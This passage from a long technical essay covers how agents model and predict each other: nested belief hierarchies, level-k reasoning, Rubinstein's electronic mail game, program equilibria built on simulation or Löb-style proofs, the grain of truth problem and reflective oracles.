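If an agent considers up to M models at each level, an agent at level n has to solve on the order of Mⁿ POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 10 for level 1, 100 for level 2 and 1,000 for level 3. Each POMDP is hard to solve, and when the number of steps is unlimited, no program can solve every POMDP. Merging equivalent models, as in the last section, reduces M, but the number of POMDPs still grows exponentially with n.

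In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz represent the beliefs at each level with a limited number of samples. This makes the beliefs smaller but doesn't reduce the number of possible policies. According to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), a rival method does reduce the number of policies, but the size of its beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

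An agent also considers only opponents at lower levels than its own. If Alice and Bob are both at level 3, Alice considers only Bobs up to level 2, so she leaves out the real Bob and the grain of truth condition may fail. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that an agent limited in this way may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. They add that an agent without this limit would have to model others' models of itself, which leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's.

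In the helping game, extra levels don't improve Alice's choice. If level-0 Bob helps half the time regardless, a level-1 Alice expects 0.5 from helping and 1.5 from refusing, so she refuses. A level-2 Alice models a level-1 Bob who refuses for the same reason, so she expects −1 from helping and 0 from refusing. Every higher level refuses too, even against an exact copy of herself. Both methods predict Bob's act from his model and hold that prediction fixed while Alice compares her own acts, so p and q are always equal. A hierarchy of ever simpler agents can't represent the resemblance between her reasoning and Bob's.

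### Endless nesting from a finite record

In some worlds, agents don't need to cut off the nesting. *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, 2008) describes a finite record from which an agent can calculate its beliefs to any depth. The record includes *trajectories*, which are sequences of world states and actions, and *histories*, which are sequences of what one agent did and saw. One table gives the probability that an agent with a particular history would assign to each trajectory. Another gives the probability of each history given a particular trajectory.

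To find out what Alice believes about Bob's beliefs, we look up which trajectories she considers likely, then which history Bob would have had in each, then what he would believe after each history. To go one layer deeper, we repeat the last two steps. Each history acts as one of Harsanyi's types.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so the method shrinks its tables in three ways. It drops sequences that every agent knows to be impossible, merges histories that lead to the same beliefs, and starts afresh whenever all the agents share the same beliefs about the current state. Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested it on a cooperative tiger game in which one agent can hear the tiger but only the other can open doors. With all three shortcuts, the beliefs were exact, and each update took a fraction of a second and didn't slow down over time. Without the shortcuts, the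 time per update grew exponentially.

In a harder test, two robots pushed boxes on a grid of 12 squares. The exact method couldn't get beyond the fifth step. Keeping only the 100 most likely sequences gave good estimates in an acceptable time, with some loss of accuracy.

The method depends on the strong assumption that every agent's policy is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The agents are uncertain only about what the others have seen. Bob's policy isn't common knowledge in Alice's case, so she can't get p and q from these tables.

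### How much depth pays

How deeply an agent should nest its models of other agents depends on those agents. *The Impact of Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (Vidal and Durfee, 1996) gives some evidence from a simulated market, in which 5 buyers and 8 sellers traded a good whose quality a buyer learned only after paying. Each seller always supplied the same quality, and higher quality cost more to produce. Vidal and Durfee ran each mix of agents 100 times, with 10,000 auctions per run.

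Level-0 agents learned by trial and error which prices paid off and had no model of anyone else. Level-1 agents kept statistics on what each of the others had done. A level-2 seller modelled the other sellers as level-1 agents and predicted their bids before making its own.

A single level-1 seller among level-0 agents gained nothing when all sellers offered the same quality, because the price settled and left little to predict. When qualities differed, the price kept changing and the level-1 seller won more sales. Its share of sales rose roughly linearly with how often the price changed.

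The extra level hurt sellers when the buyers were also at level 1. The level-1 sellers assumed that buyers were naive and charged more, but the buyers remembered the quality they had received and bought from cheaper level-0 sellers. A level-2 seller then won an overwhelming share of sales, even against some sellers with slightly better goods.

That last result needs some caution, because Vidal and Durfee gave the level-2 seller perfect models of everyone else and didn't penalize agents for computing time. The experiments support only the claim that an extra level helps when there is something left to predict and the model of the others is right.

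Experiments suggest that people use few levels of reasoning. In a common version of the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. This is about 33 at level 1 and 22 at level 2, and it approaches the equilibrium of 0 as k increases. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) found that many first guesses were near 33 and 22, and few were near 0.

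In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) assume that each player thinks the others are spread over all the lower levels. The model uses a Poisson distribution for the share of players at each level, and an average level of about 1.5 fitted the data from many games. With that average, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3, and under 7% at higher levels.

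In this model, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses about 27. The whole population averages about 33, so the best guess is about 22. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 does worse than someone who stops after two or three levels.

These numbers may understate how deeply people *can* reason. A player who guesses 22 might be unable to reason further, or might be able to but expect that others won't. The numbers also come from people playing an unfamiliar game, so Alice can infer little from them about how many levels Bob's program uses.

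### When distant layers decide the answer

Mistakes about deep layers have done little damage in the games discussed so far, but in other games those layers determine what an agent should do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them knows which game they are playing.

In the following version, Alice and Bob each choose A or B. In the ordinary game, both get 2 if they both choose A and 0 if they both choose B. In the special game, they get 2 if they both choose B and 0 if they both choose A. If they choose differently in either game, whoever chose A gets 1 and whoever chose B loses 3. So B is worth choosing only in the special game, and only if the other player is likely to choose it too.

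Alice and Bob play either an ordinary game or a special one, and only Alice sees which. The ordinary game has probability 0.51, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the game is the special one, Alice's computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer confirms the message, Alice's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer sent.

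1. If Alice's computer has sent nothing, the game is the ordinary one. She chooses A, which is better for her whatever Bob does.
2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, either the game is ordinary (0.51) or Alice's message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The game is therefore ordinary with probability 0.99, so he chooses A.
3. If Alice's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The first has probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5025, and in that case Bob chooses A. Even if he would choose B in the other case, B gives her 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 = −0.51, while A gives her at least 0. She chooses A.
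4. If Bob's computer has sent one message, either his confirmation got lost or Alice's reply to it did. Again, the first is slightly more likely, and in that case Alice chooses A by step 3. So he chooses A.

The same argument applies to every later message. After twenty messages each, both players know that the game is special, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers. They still choose A and get 0. Rubinstein concludes that even a very large finite number of these layers can differ sharply from common knowledge. *Faulty Communication* finds the same result with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

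The players would do better with fewer messages. If the system sent one message and no confirmation, Alice could choose B in the special game and Bob could choose B if he got the message. Alice would expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 from B and 0.99 from A, so neither would want to deviate. Across both games, her expected payoff would be about 1.98, compared with 1.02 when they always choose A.

If the exchange is unlimited but the players reason to a finite level, the result depends on what level-0 players do. If they choose B whenever they know the game is special, a level-1 Alice chooses B after sending at least two messages and a level-3 Alice after at least three. The number of messages she needs rises by one for every two levels. With twenty messages each, two level-3 players both choose B and get 2. Alice would go back to A only at level 39.

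If level-0 players instead choose at random, as in a no-information model, a level-1 player in the special game expects 0.5 from A and −0.5 from B. She therefore chooses A, and so does every higher-level player, however many messages they have sent. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee defend the no-information model as a faithful summary of ignorance about deeper layers, but in this game it determines the outcome at every depth.

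Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, show that this can happen very generally. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives when we repeatedly remove actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the remaining actions. When the special game is common knowledge, both A and B are rationalizable. Their theorem assumes that the possible payoffs are varied enough for any action to be dominant in some case. Then, for any rationalizable action and any n, a change in an agent's beliefs can make that action the only rationalizable one while leaving the first n layers almost exactly as they were. So when Alice has several rationalizable actions, even her first hundred layers of belief may not determine which of them is right.

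The theorem has no consequences when Alice has only one rationalizable action, as in the helping game if she counts only causal effects. She refuses regardless of what the deeper layers contain. Distant layers also matter little when each layer weakens the effect of the one below. In the guessing game, changing the level-0 guess from 50 to 60 moves a level-5 guess by 10 × (2/3)⁵, or about 1.3, and a level-10 guess by less than 0.2.

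If the target is four thirds of the average instead, each level of reasoning widens the gap between different starting guesses. A level-0 guess of 0 gives 0 at every level, but a level-0 guess of 1 grows to the maximum of 100 by level 17. A player who stopped at level 5 would see guesses of 0 and about 4, with little sign that the two starting guesses lead to opposite ends of the range.

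## Agents that read each other's programs

Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play the helping game for them. Each program receives the other's source code, may study it or run it, and then helps or refuses. Several economists and computer scientists have proposed this setting independently since the 1980s. In 2004, Tennenholtz named its solution a *program equilibrium*, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Alice's program can make its choice depend on Bob's program, even without knowing what Bob's will do, and this is enough to make mutual help stable in a single round.

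### Comparing the code

The simplest program of this kind compares the other program's text with its own, helps if the two are identical, and otherwise refuses. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If Alice submits it and Bob submits anything else, her program refuses and he gets at most 0. There is no regress because neither program predicts what the other will do.

Tennenholtz proved that the same method supports many other outcomes. Any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by randomising independently can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the amount the other could hold them to. In the helping game that amount is 0. For example, Alice could submit a program that helps 60% of the time if Bob submits a particular program that always helps, and refuses otherwise. She would average 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and he would average 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Bob couldn't gain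 by switching, because any other program would get him at most 0.

When programs compare texts, even tiny differences can prevent cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to one of the two copies, which makes both programs refuse. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on the subject, gave more examples in *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of a research podcast. One player might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, refuse, otherwise help". Two people who both want to cooperate but write their programs separately would then get nothing.

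### Simulating the other program

Alice could instead judge Bob's program by what it does. Her program runs his with her code as input, and helps if the simulated program helps. If Bob knows that she has submitted this program, his best reply is a program that always helps.

But if Bob submits the same program as Alice, the two fall into the endless loop of simulations described earlier, and neither ever answers.

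Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks this loop by adding one line at the top of the program. With a small probability e, the program helps without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

Suppose both players submit this program with e = 0.01. Alice's program probably simulates Bob's, which probably simulates hers in turn, but each new run has a 1% chance of stopping the chain. Eventually one run stops the chain and helps. Each run above it copies the result of the run below, so they all help, including Alice's real program. Two such programs therefore always help each other. The chain contains 1/e programs on average, or 100, including the real one.

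If Bob submits some other program, let x be the probability that it helps when it faces Alice's. Her program then helps with probability e + (1 − e)x, and Bob's expected payoff is

3[e + (1 − e)x] − x = 3e + (2 − 3e)x.

Bob gets 3e from a program that always refuses (x = 0) and 2 from one that always helps (x = 1). His payoff rises with x when e is below 2/3, so in that case he can't do better than a program that always helps Alice's. This is the earlier condition p − q > 1/3, because Alice's program helps with probability p = 1 if Bob's helps and q = e if it refuses.

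| e | Average length of the chain | Payoff for always refusing | Payoff for always helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

Alice can shorten the chain by raising e, but she will then help more refusers.

In the finite hierarchies of the last section, every level above the bottom refused, because each agent chose its best reply to a fixed prediction of the other. Here the bottom level helps and each program copies the one below, so every level helps. Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. He shows how to turn other strategies that react only to the last move into programs in the same way. These programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them.

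Like tit for tat, the program helps anyone who helps it, even a program that would have helped regardless. Alice gets 2 with such a program when she could have had 3 by refusing to help it. Filan considers this a drawback, since an agent that treats everything around it as a possible partner will do favours for objects that won't respond. Oesterheld is less sure, because Bob might pick his program at random from a list in which the first always helps, the second helps only those who help the first, the third helps only those who help the second, and so on. If Alice's program refuses to help the first, it may be doing so inside a simulation run by the second, and would then lose the second's help.

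### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − e, each run starts an average of 2(1 − e) new runs, which is more than one when e is below 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the process then finishes with probability at most e/(1 − e), which is 1/9 when e = 0.1.

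A program could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish everyone by refusing to cooperate. It fails when a punisher needs to know who refused first. In one of the paper's games, players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can punish only by moving 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it take the 8, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 refused first or was punishing player 3.

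Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program calculate its own depth before it simulates any program. The program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below e. Suppose e = 0.1 and the list begins 0.73, 0.41, 0.88, 0.05. Three numbers come before 0.05, so the program is at depth 3. It then runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one, two or three numbers removed from the front, which puts them at depths 2, 1 and 0. At depth 0, a program answers without simulating any program.

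Since depth falls with every simulation, the process ends for any number of players. Each program also has access to everyone's actions at all lower depths, so it can identify who refused first. But the number of runs multiplies at each level, and for small e the expected running time is infinite. Most runs are duplicates, though, so a program that stores and reuses its results has a finite expected running time.

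Cooper and colleagues prove that if these programs all read the same random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. If each program has its own random numbers, the paper gives a similarly broad result only for games in which every payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's act. The helping game is one of these, since Alice gets 3b − a.

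A game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces does not qualify. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each, but a lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

Suppose each pirate's program has its own random numbers, and let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 could submit a program that defects only at depth t or more. Even if the others responded by defecting too, pirate 1 would average at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Lawyers cost pirate 1 only 1 gold piece, while defecting unnoticed gains 4, so the lawyers deter this plan only if pirate 2 notices often enough. Pirate 2's program notices only at depth t + 1 or more, so it must reach that depth with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at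 those depths, and to deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. Full cooperation is therefore unstable for *any* programs that use the others' code only by running it, apart from programs that punish by refusing to halt, which the proof excludes. We don't yet know exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain.

### Watching the same simulation

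In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) replace the separate simulations with one that both agents watch. Suppose first that a device simulates Alice and Bob playing the helping game once, shows them the result, and then lets them play for real. Having seen a simulation, the agents know that they are the real ones, so both refuse to help, whatever it showed.

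In *recursive joint simulation*, the simulated agents have the device too. Each time a pair of agents uses it, it fails with probability e, say 1%, and they must choose immediately. Otherwise it simulates their whole situation, including another use of the device. The deepest pair chooses first, the pair above sees the result and chooses next, and so on up to the real pair, who see the full record. Only the real pair's choices affect the payoffs.

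An agent about to choose can see how many simulations lie below it but not how many levels lie above. Kovarik and colleagues show that it should assign probability e to being real and (1 − e)ⁿe to being n levels down. Suppose Alice and Bob each help unless the record contains a refusal, and Alice considers refusing. If she is real, she gets 3 instead of 2. If she is simulated, every pair above will see her refusal and refuse too, so the real Alice will get 0 instead of 2. Her expected payoff is 3e from refusing and 2 from helping, so she helps if e is below 2/3, the same threshold as for random stopping.

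Alice has an ordinary causal reason to help, because a simulated Alice's act affects what the real Bob sees. Kovarik and colleagues point out that cooperation in their setting therefore doesn't depend on the disputed evidential reasoning that Lewis rejected.

They also prove that recursive joint simulation is equivalent to a repeated game, for any underlying game and any number of players. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. If the game continues after each round with probability 1 − e, round k takes place with probability (1 − e)^(k−1). Multiplying all payoffs by e, to turn the total into an average, gives round k a weight of e(1 − e)^(k−1). This is also the probability that the real choice is the kth in the joint simulation, so every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both settings.

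Known results about repeated games therefore apply here, including unwelcome ones. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, and one agent may be able to extort the other, for example by insisting on refusing whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the helping game. If the device never runs more than 100, two agents who have seen 100 know that they are real and refuse. Two agents who have seen 99 know that any pair above them will refuse anyway, so they refuse too, and the same reasoning continues down to the pair who have seen none. For the agents to cooperate, the nesting has to end at a point they can't foresee, so that none of them can tell that they are real.

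How hard this is to arrange depends on the task. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob letting a third person, Cecile, donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts donated in the simulations below it and returns an amount. Cecile can easily run these programs without revealing which run counts. If the programs had to make the payments through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, she would need a convincing replica of the bank.

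### Proof instead of simulation

A program can also reason about Bob's code without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed a program that helps if it can prove that the other program helps, and otherwise refuses. If Alice and Bob both use this program, it seems to face the same regress as before. What Bob's program does depends on what it can prove about Alice's, which depends on what hers can prove about his. But *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic, shows that each program can prove that the other helps, so both help.

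Take a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic that proves only true statements, and write □X for "the axioms prove X". Löb's theorem is:

*If the axioms prove □X → X, then they prove X.*

The statement □X → X means that X is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this only for statements X that they also prove. If X is "0 = 1", for instance, □X → X is equivalent to the claim that the axioms do not prove 0 = 1. Consistent axioms can't prove that claim about themselves, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

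Now let A be the statement "Alice's program helps" and B the statement "Bob's program helps".

1. From the code, A is true exactly when □B is true, and B is true exactly when □A is true.
2. Suppose the axioms prove "A and B". Then they prove A and they prove B, so □A and □B are true.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code and basic facts about proofs, so the axioms can reproduce them. The axioms therefore prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
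5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
6. Each program can therefore find a proof that the other helps, and both help.

The programs need not be copies, since the argument uses only the rule each follows. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the simpler case in which the program plays itself and X is "this program helps". If Bob submits a program that refuses, there is no proof that it helps, so Alice's program refuses too. Bob then gets 0 instead of the 3e he would get under random stopping.

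The same six steps can also show that both programs refuse. This happens if each program refuses when it can prove that the other refuses, and otherwise helps. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, whoever writes the program has to make it look for a proof of the good outcome.

### Limited searches and a shorter derivation

No actual program can follow the rule exactly, because a search for a proof may go on forever and no general method can determine that there is nothing to find. Andrew Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, first in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and then in a 2019 journal paper. Each program checks every proof up to a fixed length and refuses to help if none of them works. Both programs still help if their limits are long enough, even if the limits differ.

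A proof that Bob's search succeeds can be short enough for Alice's program to check, because it can reason about the search as a whole instead of listing every step. Even a limit of a million characters takes only seven digits to write down.

*Payor's lemma* gives a shorter way to prove cooperation. It states that if the axioms prove □(□X → X) → X, then they prove X. Its derivation needs only two facts about proof: if the axioms prove Y, they also prove □Y, and if they prove Y → Z, they also prove □Y → □Z.

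1. X → (□X → X). This is a truth of logic, since a true X is implied by anything.
2. □X → □(□X → X), from line 1.
3. □(□X → X) → X, by assumption.
4. □X → X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□X → X), because the axioms have proved line 4.
6. X, from lines 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, let X be "both programs help", and let each program help if it can prove □X → X. If the axioms prove □X → X, both programs help, so X is true. This implication is the assumption in line 3, so the lemma gives X. The usual proof of Löb's theorem is longer because it also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability.

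This kind of program is also safe against a Bob who always refuses. X is then false and has no proof. By Löb's theorem, a proof of □X → X would yield a proof of X, so □X → X has no proof either, and Alice's program refuses.

### Cost, robustness and what Alice must know

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes an obvious weakness in each method. Random stopping can take a long time, and proving what an arbitrary program will do is very hard. Filan finds random stopping somewhat wasteful, because the programs call each other about 1/e times just to pass the same answer up the chain. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on e. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a program could recognise an opponent of its own kind and draw the depth of the chain at random instead of making the calls.

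Finding a proof can take far more computation than running a long chain of simulations. If proofs are written in an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters to check. Proof takes little computation only if the program's author already knows the argument and builds it in, so that the program just has to check that the argument applies to Bob's code.

Random stopping also requires less of Alice's program, which must be able to run Bob's code but doesn't have to analyze it. Two programs that always act alike get the same treatment, however different their code is. A program that relies on proofs can also handle extra spaces and rearranged lines, but other differences in the code may prevent it from finding a proof. Cooper and colleagues warn that if Bob's program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

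However, a proof can require less of Bob's code than a simulation, which needs all the code his program might run. If the program begins with a rule that determines its choice, a proof can use that rule alone.

Alice's and Bob's programs can help each other even if they use different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines programs of different kinds playing each other, and Oesterheld described a simple case to Filan. Bob's program uses random stopping, so it either helps at once or copies Alice's. Alice's program helps if it can prove that Bob's helps whenever Alice's does. That is easy to prove from how Bob's program works, so both programs help. Tennenholtz's program requires the two programs to have identical text, which is a much stronger requirement, but Alice and Bob must still both have written programs that reward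 help.

### Whether arguments avoid the regress

Critch also argues that agents like these should use arguments instead of simulations, because nested arguments don't run on forever as nested simulations do. He is right about idealised programs. The expression □A covers everything that Bob's program might prove about Alice's, so a proof can refer to his reasoning without repeating it. But nested simulations also end if each one has a random chance of stopping. That leaves only the claim that arguments take less computation, which holds only for agents that can prove things about each other.

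Real agents mostly can't read each other's programs. Filan and Oesterheld both treat proofs about the other agent's program as a stand-in for good beliefs about that agent, and Filan hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, an online post about research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to doubt this. When researchers there moved from proofs to probabilistic predictions, including those of logical inductors, they lost the kind of cooperation that Löb's theorem had provided.

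The helping game shows how this can happen. Suppose each program helps if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to the other helping. If both predictions are 0.99, both programs help and both predictions are accurate. If both are 0.01, both programs refuse and the predictions are just as accurate. Accurate prediction alone doesn't exclude the second case. For proof searchers, Löb's theorem does, because the proof of mutual help exists whatever the programs predict.

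Many of the programs people have written for such games use cruder methods. Filan took part in a tournament that limited the length and running time of the programs, and many entries searched the opponent's code for text that meant "I will cooperate". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which he thought the winning program contained the text that other programs were looking for but refused to cooperate.

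Another objection is that adopting a proof-based rule is itself a choice, and an agent has to make it before it has the proof. Suppose Alice is a program that always refuses, and she is considering whether to rewrite herself as a proof searcher. Let r be the probability that Bob would help the new program but not the old one, and u the probability that he would help either. Assume that otherwise he refuses both. The change gains her 2 in the first case and loses her 1 in the second, because she would be helping someone who would have helped her for nothing. If the search costs k, she should make the change when

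2r − u > k.

With r = 0.3 and u = 0.2, the change is worth making if the search costs less than 0.4. With r = 0.05 and the same u, it isn't worth making even if the search is free. The value of r depends on how Bob's code would respond to a program that doesn't exist yet, so Alice must again estimate the output of code she can't finish running. If she never makes the change, she never gets evidence about r, just as a market gets no useful evidence about p when Alice always refuses. Two agents could each underestimate r and go on refusing forever.

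This objection is weaker in the helping game than it first appears. A proof searcher that finds no proof refuses, so an agent that wrongly becomes one loses at most 1 plus whatever the search subtracts from its payoff. The agent has more to get right when the programs can aim at different cooperative outcomes. For example, Alice's and Bob's programs might each help 60% of the time if they can prove that the other always helps. Neither program ever helps more than 60% of the time, so neither finds its proof, and both refuse.

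## Consistent mutual prediction as a fixed point

Alice and Bob usually can't read each other's code, but if they meet many times, each can learn from what the other does. Suppose Alice lists the strategies Bob might be using, gives each a probability, updates after every round, and plays her best reply to her updated beliefs. Bob does the same with her. Her predictions can become accurate only if her list includes a Bob who is learning about her in the same way.

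### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other in an infinitely repeated game if they meet the grain of truth condition, which requires each player to give positive probability to the others' actual strategies. They also proved that play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The theorem assumes that the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs.

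The condition is hard to meet because each player's best reply depends on their own list and must also be on the other player's list. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who use that same set as their list.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small set of strategies that works, and we can adapt it to the helping game. Strategy gₜ helps before round t and refuses from then on, but it starts refusing earlier if the other player refuses first. Once anyone has refused, every strategy in the set keeps refusing, so refusing is also the best reply. Before that, a player only has to decide when to stop helping. If Alice is sure that Bob is playing g₁₀, her best strategy is g₉, which refuses from round 9, unless she cares very little about later rounds.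 Whatever she believes about Bob's stopping time, her best strategy is in the set.

Adding tit for tat to the set breaks this property. Tit for tat goes back to helping as soon as Alice does, so after both have refused, she might lose 1 by helping once and then get 2 in every later round. No strategy in the set would do that.

Adding her new strategy to Bob's list doesn't solve the problem. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes, the addition changes Bob's beliefs, so his best reply may change to a strategy that isn't on Alice's list, and adding that strategy to her list changes her best reply again. The set of strategies has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies of the players who use it. Listing every strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of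 them positive probability.

### Two impossibility results

In the game of *matching pennies*, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. If Alice's strategy is deterministic and Bob learns to predict it, he can win every round, so she isn't playing a best reply. The same is true with the roles reversed. Two deterministic players therefore can't both predict each other and both play best replies.

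John Nachbar published general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them as showing that, in repeated games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
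- For every randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Roughly, the third condition lets us replace a randomised reply with a deterministic one, and the second then guarantees an opponent who beats that deterministic reply every time. The result doesn't apply to the helping game, where refusing gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

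Foster and Young (2001) found another obstacle by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. Alice is willing to randomise in matching pennies only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If matching on heads pays her 1.01 and matching on tails pays 1, she has to believe that Bob will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. When the extra amount is a random real number, her belief almost never has the exact value required. So neither she nor Bob randomises, and both are deterministic players again.

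### A device that answers questions about its own users

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, get around the conflict in matching pennies by putting the randomness in the device that makes the predictions. They consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may itself consult O. For programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle is *reflective* if

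Pr(M outputs 1) > p implies that O(M, p) = 1, and

Pr(M outputs 1) < p implies that O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Its answers to separate calls are independent.

This freedom at the boundary is enough to handle a program designed to contradict the oracle. Let M query O(M, 0.5), using quining to refer to its own code, and output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

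1. If x is below 0.5, M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, so the oracle must always answer 1. Then x is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If x is above 0.5, M outputs 1 with probability below 0.5, so the oracle must always answer 0. Then x is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If x is 0.5, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

So the oracle answers 1 half the time, and so does M. If M asks about 0.8 instead, the same reasoning shows that M outputs 1 with probability 0.8. In the similar case described earlier, a logical inductor's price only approached 0.80, while the oracle's answers are consistent with the correct probability from the start.

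Alice's program can use the oracle to estimate how likely Bob's program is to help, without running Bob's program. She asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to an interval of width 1/1,024. Bob's program can do the same with hers, and because neither program runs the other, there is no endless loop. Alice can get as close to the probability as she likes with this search, but she can't use it to establish for certain that the probability is exactly 0.5. If she could, M could use the same method to contradict itself.

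If a program M might run forever, the oracle must answer 1 when M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 when M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then behaves as if M outputs 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The missing 0.2 can be divided between the two outputs in any way, so the oracle's answers don't reveal whether a program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that programs can't in general use reflective oracles to decide halting.

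### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof starts with a table of guesses. For each program M, let v(M) be a guess at the probability that M outputs 1. For each question, let r(M, p) be a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1. We then revise both sets of guesses:

- The new r(M, p) is 1 if v(M) > p and 0 if v(M) < p. If v(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- The new v(M) comes from looking one step ahead in M's run. If the step is a coin toss that leads to program N with probability 0.3 and to N′ with probability 0.7, the new guess is 0.3v(N) + 0.7v(N′). If the step is a call to the oracle, r supplies the weights. If M has halted, the new guess is its output.

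A table that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. For any program M that always halts, applying the second rule step by step shows that v(M) is the true probability, so the first rule gives the right answers.

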